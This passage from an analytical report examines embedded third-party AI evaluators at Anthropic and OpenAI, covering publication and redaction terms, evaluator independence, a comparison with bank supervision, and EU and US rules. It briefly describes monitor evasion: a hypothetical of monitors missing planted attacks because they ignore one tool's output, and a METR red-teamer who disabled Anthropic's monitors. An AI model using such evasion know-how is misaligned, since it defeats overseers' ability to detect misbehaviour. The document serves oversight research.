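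METR needed the deeper access to make its own estimate of acceleration. The internal models gave it newer evidence than the August report contained, the compute records let it rule out one explanation, and the interviews showed that the people doing the research disagreed. In its review of the February report, METR had shown that a survey of 16 employees was poor evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. By November, it could both criticise the company's case and estimate the acceleration independently.

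We can't determine from the October and November reviews how much the same access would have improved METR's work on misalignment. The November team had much more time as well as more data, and more time with the internal report might have improved the October review too. Researchers can also put benchmark scores on a common, if imperfect, scale, but they have no comparable scale for hidden misalignment. A model that successfully conceals its goals might leave no clear trace in the records an evaluator asks to see.

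METR's February and November reviews covered the same subject, which makes them easier to compare, but between them Anthropic developed stronger models and changed the wording of its threshold. For a cleaner test, METR and Anthropic could have two teams review the same section of the next Risk Report for the same number of weeks, one with only the internal text and the other with data and interviews as well. Each team would write down its conclusions before seeing the other's.

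## Who decides what the public may read?

METR's published study of acceleration at Anthropic leaves out much of what its team saw. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, but METR was free to tell readers how much the removals mattered. Evaluators elsewhere have worked under quite different terms, and in some cases the company could have stopped publication.

### From company approval to free publication

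The possible terms, from the most company control to the least, are:

1. Approval of the whole text. The evaluator can publish nothing until the company agrees to the wording. The company can hold out for changes, or stop a report simply by not answering.
2. A veto. The evaluator can publish unless the company objects. The company can still stop the report, but it has to decide to do so.
3. Redaction of non-public facts. The company can remove facts that the evaluator learned from it, but it can't block the report or rewrite the conclusions.
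4. Redaction that the evaluator can disclose. The company has the same power, but readers learn that it used it and whether the missing material mattered.
5. Free publication. The evaluator decides, though it may still choose to leave out details that would help an attacker.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitors missed 30 of 100 planted attacks because they never read the output of one tool. A company with approval rights could insist on the wording "the monitors missed some attacks". A company that can only redact could remove the numbers and the tool's name, which might leave nearly the same sentence. If the evaluator can disclose the redaction, readers at least learn that a figure was removed and that the conclusion depended on it.

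A lab's right to redact can come close to a veto over publication when nearly everything in a report is non-public, as is often the case in embedded work. The evaluator's control over its own conclusions therefore matters a great deal.

### Where real engagements fall

| Engagement | What the company could do | What the evaluator could tell readers | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | Keep all findings confidential | Only what the companies allowed | Below the scale |
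| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or refuse METR's post | That OpenAI's staff had to approve it | Approval |
| METR's summary for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Review and edit the draft | A text that METR had also approved | Approval by both sides |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had these powers and redacted nothing | Veto, not used |
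| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public facts | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant | Redaction, partly disclosed |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Disclosed redaction |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information | How redactions affect the conclusions | Disclosed redaction, with an extra rule for staff conversations |

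In these engagements, no evaluator was completely free to publish its findings. METR came closest with its reports on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, because it didn't need the developers' cooperation. Evaluators therefore tend to have more freedom to publish when developers have given them less access.

The terms have improved since 2023, but not steadily. The Frontier Risk Report was published in May 2026 without company approval, but a month later METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under a veto but expected different terms for future work. METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems to have such terms. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), Anthropic can redact certain sensitive categories but has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

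Anthropic's decision not to use its veto is only weak evidence that it would tolerate a damning review, because readers see only the reviews that a company chose not to veto. Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions during the publication process, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write a more cautious first draft.

### What the companies could do to the Frontier Risk Report

METR was unusually open about the terms of its Frontier Risk Report. The four companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them explicitly that this was a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

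But any company could have left the pilot without public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This creates a selection problem, because a company with embarrassing results had more reason to leave than one with good results, and readers would not have known that it took part. METR's staff probably couldn't have told them. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with labs and its non-public access to models, as well as the results.

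The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mention these removals individually.

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the overall assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a government or customer might reasonably want to know which of the four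 companies had the worst monitoring.

METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that the companies changed them. METR says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### How to read a redaction summary statement

A redaction summary statement is useful because it separates a report that is missing trivial details from one that is missing its main evidence. METR's statements from 2026 show three different cases:

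- In the October misalignment review, Anthropic had made no redactions.
- In the Frontier Risk Report, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.
- In the November acceleration assessment, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A reader can take the October review as complete, apart from whatever the reviewers chose to leave out. The statement in the Frontier Risk Report means that METR thought the missing facts would not have changed its conclusions, but it is easy to misread as a claim that the companies removed nothing.

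METR set out its general approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under its transparency principles, as METR applied them in November, it can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. Companies can still redact information, but the principles are meant to stop them from doing so without the public knowing. METR judges which redactions were important.

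The statement also covers only what the company removed from the evaluator's text. If a company leaves evidence out of its own report, there is no redaction to disclose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case like this. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

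### The November 2026 redactions

The acceleration assessment was the first serious test of METR's October principles. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it did, including a finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic used its right to redact evidence, saying that the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster.

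METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. METR says the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Its companion review of Anthropic's Risk Report, written under the same terms, also describes all the important redactions.

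According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. This makes the loss worse, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz also regretted the redactions when discussing whether anything would stop progress from accelerating further, which is probably the question on which outside experts would most like to check METR's reasoning.

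The published benchmark data can't replace the missing evidence, since they are compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. Readers learn from METR's statement that the stronger evidence exists and roughly what kind it is. This is better than an undisclosed redaction, but it doesn't let anyone check the answer.

### Parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the letter, Anthropic accepted that this makes METR's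 work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but argued that this was no reason to withhold a confidential copy from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

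Byrne is right that these are separate questions. Anthropic's stated reason is that the information could help other developers, and a parliamentary committee does not develop AI. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and committee members might struggle with research data that puzzled the researchers. But those are reasons to control how the committee sees the report, for instance in a supervised reading room with a technical adviser. White does not explain in the letter why such an arrangement would be unacceptable.

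### Facts that come from conversations

Under the OpenAI terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish a fact it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally attests that the fact is true or Apollo has independent proof.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks while agents were running. Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring logs, and then it wouldn't need to rely on the engineer's word. If it has no access to those logs, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report that the monitor was off. It could still write that OpenAI declined to confirm a fact relevant to whether its monitors would detect subversion, and that Apollo is therefore less confident that they would.

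The rule guards against staff mistakes and can also give readers better evidence. An attestation puts the company on record, and if it is false, someone who knows that could later contradict it.

However, OpenAI controls both ways of publishing the fact. It decides whether to attest, and it selected most of the records that Apollo could use as independent proof. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody raised the subject. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, so OpenAI might easily guess who it was. An engineer who realises this may decide not to mention the monitor.

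Apollo's other publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit will be hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding about an internal system will nearly always contain something confidential. Apollo's best protection is probably its right to explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to assess a conclusion. This goes further than METR's statements, which focus on whether the evaluator's findings depended on the missing material.

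Transluce's terms are stricter on internal-only models, since any finding about one of them would have to stay with OpenAI and its board committee.

### Why evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts

An evaluator could in principle tell the public only whether a company's models are safe enough, much as an auditor signs off a company's accounts. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this would be premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants have settled methods and standard claims to check, but AI researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims about this are also mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

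Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would then still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement about difficult scientific questions. Apollo's claim-based design instead starts with a claim specific enough to test. The two approaches can work together, but somebody has to do the exploratory work that shows which claims are worth testing.

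Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence. First, competing companies rarely share safety methods privately, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public documents, which are often not detailed enough for them to copy what worked. Second, publication would bring in scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development. Third, it would let people judge the evaluators' work. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody will be able to tell whether a company has hired a friendly evaluator.

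The third reason seems the most important for embedded evaluation, because outsiders have few other ways to tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one. Two teams could each spend four months at a company and report that they "found no serious problems", even if one had searched a million transcripts and the other had only read the company's slides.

Cotra accepts that evaluators won't be perfectly transparent, because they have limited staff and need to protect companies' intellectual property. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on the report, still thinks a careful reader could use it to interpret the incident about as well as the investigators could. Readers of the November assessment, which METR published six weeks after Cotra's essay, could not do the same.

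### The case for secrecy

Anthropic justifies the November redactions partly on safety grounds. If its records show which methods made research faster, publishing them could speed up every other developer, including those with worse safeguards. People who want AI development to slow down should take this argument seriously. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

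Attackers could use a precise account of which attacks a monitor misses to get past it, at least until the company fixes the problem. Delaying publication until the fix is in place is often enough to prevent this.

Secrecy may also produce more evidence overall. A company that expected evaluators to publish everything they saw would probably show them less, leaving them with less worth publishing. In its October announcement, Anthropic presents deep access as a substitute for publishing sensitive information. Evaluators see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

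In a note on what companies should disclose, summarised in *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR warns that disclosure rules could also encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. A company that has to publish every alarming test result can protect itself by running fewer tests. Rules that also require particular tests would reduce this incentive.

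These are good arguments for withholding some kinds of evidence, but much weaker ones for withholding others. A training method that doubles the speed of research is valuable to competitors, and publishing it would do little to help the public judge whether a model is safe. The public can learn much more from the number of times agents tried to disable their monitors, which would rarely help a competitor build a stronger model. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that publishing them would do the company some harm without much improving public understanding of the risk. The November evidence is harder to classify because it was about the speed of research itself, so the facts most relevant to the risk were also valuable to competitors.

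METR's note suggests tiered disclosure for information that a company can't safely publish, with the company sharing it with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This would suit the November evidence well. A second group of experts could read the full report and say publicly whether they agreed with METR's interpretation, without revealing what they had read. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement of ambiguous evidence.

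### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Redaction rules apply only to what an evaluator has already learned, and much of that comes from employees. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", which raised the question of what employees can safely say. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information."

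OpenAI did not publicly say what the information was or who had received it. The connection to METR comes from Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive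 information* reports the company's position that the researchers broke its rules for handling sensitive information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company never authorised, and a company has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules. But a company could use vague rules to punish someone for being too helpful to an investigator. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what Korbak told METR and what his instructions were, and OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish either.

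The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if they were justified. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI announced its embedded pilot about five weeks later. Employees on Apollo's list of approved staff at least know they are allowed to talk to the evaluators, which may protect them from a similar dispute. The list doesn't protect an employee who isn't on it and has seen something important. That person would be safer if a written rule allowed any employee to report a safety concern to an embedded evaluator. The rule would leave the evaluator and the company to argue afterwards about what the public may read.

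## Are the evaluators independent and strong enough?

The right to publish a damaging finding is useful only if the evaluator has enough skilled people to make the finding and is willing to publish it. Both are open to doubt, because small teams are checking some of the richest companies in the world and need those companies' permission to do most of the work.

Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others:

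- Ownership: the company, or one of its competitors, may own part of the evaluator or help govern it.
- Payment: the company may pay for the evaluation, or give the evaluator something else of value.
- Other business: the evaluator may sell the company other services, or make money from its products.
- Personal ties: the evaluator's staff may be friends, partners or former colleagues of the people they assess, or may hope to work with them.
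- Continued access: the evaluator may need the company's goodwill to do its next evaluation.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating, or depend on it financially or operationally. Because only the company can supply an unreleased model, a strict reading would rule out anyone who tests one, so in practice independence is a matter of degree.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

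The harshest criticism came from SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, soon after Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff are too few and too close to Anthropic's, its finances are not really separate, and Anthropic can remove it at any time.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under similar rules.

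METR has a conflict-of-interest policy that commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Readers of a disclosure know to be careful, but they can't tell how much to discount a finding because two people are friends. METR's record is more informative. It found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate, and in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might already have crossed a warning threshold. These disagreements make it unlikely that METR simply protects its friends, but they don't rule out a subtler bias. An evaluator could avoid some questions out of politeness, and readers wouldn't know.

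Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could do this without any lab's permission, and it seems like a good idea.

METR is more independent of the labs financially than socially. Its income includes donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations. An organisation with that much funding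 can risk annoying a lab more easily than one that depends on its next contract.

Gyges objects that METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units labs use to charge for their models. These gifts can be large, as the theft of about $600,000 worth of METR's access in March showed. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but without free ones it would have to buy access or run fewer experiments. It could now afford to buy tokens at the normal price for at least some of its work on public models.

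The rest of the financial argument is more indirect. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of AI nonprofits, and Gyges notes that its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation METR spun out of and a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits that this can't be proved. Even if the money was meant for METR, it's not clear how Coefficient could use a grant made through RAND to change a METR finding.

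The overlap is better evidence of how few people fund and staff this field. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for these links. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the same names recur across the boards and staff of evaluation organisations. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

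The two complaints about money suggest opposite biases. Donors with a stake in Anthropic might prefer reassuring results, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out. A shared outlook can also affect which risks evaluators study, and you couldn't detect that from a conflict-of-interest form.

### How much can a small team check?

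Gyges cites a press report that METR has about 35 employees, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on model evaluations. That may be too pessimistic, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff, although some of them do more general research. METR is also growing. Between March and June 2026, it hired researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, and made some of its infrastructure contractors full-time employees.

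But METR's workload has grown too. It has six people at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, and it also tests models before release, investigates incidents and does its own research. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and Gyges argues that METR could not even record what the company is doing, let alone check it.

A small team can learn a lot from a sample, so METR doesn't need to record everything. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 transcripts chosen at random and finds no attempt to disable a monitor. If 1% of all transcripts contained such an attempt, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing them all. The evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that the company didn't influence the selection and the evaluator would recognise an attempt.

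For serious misbehaviour, though, a rate of 1% would be far too high. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents, and 1% of those would be 4.8 million. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, an evaluator would need to check a sample of about 3 million transcripts and find no misbehaviour. Only an AI system could read that many, so the result would depend on how well that system recognised misbehaviour. The system might also be a model from the company being assessed.

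Finding a weakness takes far fewer people than showing that there are none. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so the same attack would be very hard for a current model.

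METR can't fix its capacity problem with money alone, because the people it needs are often people the labs want to hire as well.

### What happens if Anthropic loses patience?

Anthropic's power to end the arrangement may be the most important objection, though Gyges treats it as the least important, because better disclosure and more donations wouldn't remove that power. A company can opt out of this oversight by asking METR to leave, which it couldn't do if the law required the oversight.

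METR has acknowledged a milder form of this pressure. Its need to stay on good terms with companies shaped its Frontier Risk Report, including the decision to let them withdraw without public notice. Such pressure can affect evaluators' judgments even when everyone acts in good faith, because evaluators who hope to be invited back may give the company the benefit of the doubt on many close calls.

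Publicity gives METR some protection. Amodei publicly promised to embed evaluators, so removing METR after a critical report would be very embarrassing. Publicity protects METR much less against a company that takes weeks to answer each request or offers a smaller scope next time.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its top priority at the time was developing the science of evaluations, and it wanted to design tests that governments, labs or other outsiders could use. Gyges accuses METR of complicity in a false comparison because it did not correct Amodei's analogy with bank regulators. The statement is only a partial defence, since METR made it before Amodei's essay and has since taken on much more ambitious work. METR should say publicly whether the disclaimer still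 applies.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two days after Gyges's essay, a coalition of twelve research organisations proposed terms for embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed too, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want from their hosts. It has five conditions:

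1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
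3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a bad report.
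5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

METR does well on the funding part of the fourth condition because Anthropic can't cut off donations to METR. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI does not meet the fifth condition, because Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved.

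The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of how to write down such terms. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it. Its two main requirements for independence are that the company has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as equity stakes and evaluation staff who also work for the company or its direct competitors.

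Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist misses many ordinary conflicts of interest. Its employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

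Some evaluators have worked for, or discussed working for, the labs they assessed. One evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, the checklist for that report doesn't mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI.

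Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the job negotiations, so METR, to its credit, appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. But someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic has an obvious reason not to upset the company, and it would be better for METR to take that person off the assessment.

No checklist could solve some of the other problems Bak-Coleman raises. For example, an evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but every evaluator of unreleased models would have to disclose the same thing.

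### Evaluators with commercial ties

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result and won't take separate grants or investments from a company it evaluates. It also recuses any employee with a financial interest in that company. Apollo argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, in which evaluators receive fair pay.

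Under these rules, a lab can't pay Apollo more for a good result, but it can hire a different evaluator next time. In 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), and it will need repeat customers. But fees can pay for a larger staff than donors may be willing to fund.

Accenture has a much bigger conflict of interest. In December 2025, nine months before Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses use Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An Accenture team that found Claude unsafe would be criticising a product that its colleagues sell services for. Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation work.

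On any natural reading, this fails the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant commercial business. (Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership on the day the forum published the letter.) But Accenture can assign far more people than METR can, and its staff are less likely to belong to the same social circle as Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the total that METR raised in its six months of fundraising. These advantages could make Accenture very useful for finding problems, but its public assurances about Anthropic should carry less weight than METR's.

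Goodfire has a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Since Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, a leak of confidential information to Anthropic seems a greater danger than a biased public verdict.

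Labs could loosen these ties by paying into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes this because donations are unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. With shared funding, a lab could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But the Forum is the labs' own industry body, so somebody else would have to choose the evaluators, and each lab could still refuse to give them access.

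### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he promised to embed evaluators, but American bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

| | Bank supervisors in the United States | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The bank must admit them | The company invites them and can end the arrangement |
| Records | They can examine all of the bank's affairs | They see what the agreement covers, and the company can refuse requests |
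| Interviews | They can question a bank's officers under oath | Staff take part voluntarily, and sometimes need prior approval |
| Obstruction | Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime | The company risks its reputation and perhaps a contract dispute |
| Correction | Their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove officers | They can make recommendations and publish criticism |
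| Funding | Largely compulsory fees or the central bank's own income | Donations, or fees that the company agrees to pay |
| Later jobs | Senior examiners must generally wait a year before working for a bank they examined | The evaluator sets its own rules |
| Publication | Examination reports are normally confidential | They can publish their conclusions, subject to redaction |

Gyges is therefore right that the comparison is misleading about authority, though wrong to claim that bank regulators will send bank employees to prison, which is an exaggeration. Regulators can refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, but a court has to convict.

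The funding row shows that a supervisor can take money from the company it supervises and still be independent. Banks pay fees to some of their supervisors, but the law requires those fees, so a bank can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding.

Supervisors also don't always use the legal powers they have. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and employees who were afraid to speak up. One employee told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. Capture means that overseers start to serve the interests of those they oversee.

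The New York Fed later hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, who worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to change that finding, but the New York Fed denied that this was the reason.

METR's team at Anthropic could face the same pressure to defer, without the legal powers. It depends on Anthropic's staff for explanations, works beside them every day, and may include people who already know them socially. Its main advantage is that it can publish. Beim's findings stayed confidential until a federal inquiry into the crisis released them, whereas METR published its disagreement with Anthropic a week after its team finished work there.

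Evaluators and labs could adopt some of the protections used in banking without a new law. METR could rotate its staff between companies and require them to wait a year before taking a job at one they had assessed. Anthropic could agree to host METR for a fixed term. It could still end the arrangement early, but it would have to publish its reasons.

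## What do laws and governments require?

Legislators have only recently started writing rules about outside evaluation of AI, whereas bank supervisors get their powers from law. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires an AI company to let evaluators work inside it. The EU comes closest to requiring an outside test before release, but it does so through a code that companies can decline to sign. American state laws mostly require companies to publish information, although Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028.

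| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires from outsiders | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | An independent evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | A pre-deployment evaluation, or an embedded team that also tests the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing, but large companies must disclose whether outsiders took part | Any of the three arrangements, or none |
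| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No annual audit | Any of the three, or none |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit of compliance | An external review of the company's records, or an embedded team that is independent enough |
| UK and US government testing | Voluntary | Whatever the company and the institute agree | Usually a pre-deployment evaluation |
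| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company | A pre-deployment evaluation and an embedded team |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators. The expectation that developers use them comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

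Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Companies that did sign are normally expected to have an outside evaluation in addition to running their own tests. These outside evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

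A signatory can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, which the company judges partly by comparing benchmark scores. This is sensible for a minor update, and METR used similar reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But benchmark scores mostly measure what a model can do, not how often it deceives people. Each update in a series of small ones could also qualify for the exception.

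In the second case, the company has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The drafters had to allow for this because few organisations can do rigorous work, and several now have teams committed to Anthropic or OpenAI for months. The exception could also reward a company for offering evaluators bad terms, such as too little time. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for that reason. If every good evaluator turned a company down for the same reason, the Commission would have to decide whether the company's efforts had been reasonable.

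Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access. The Code's examples include activations, gradients, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Together, these amount to white-box access. But they are only examples, so a company could argue that less access was adequate for its model. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels to try to settle such arguments in advance.

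The Code's figure of 20 business days for testing is also an example, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code.

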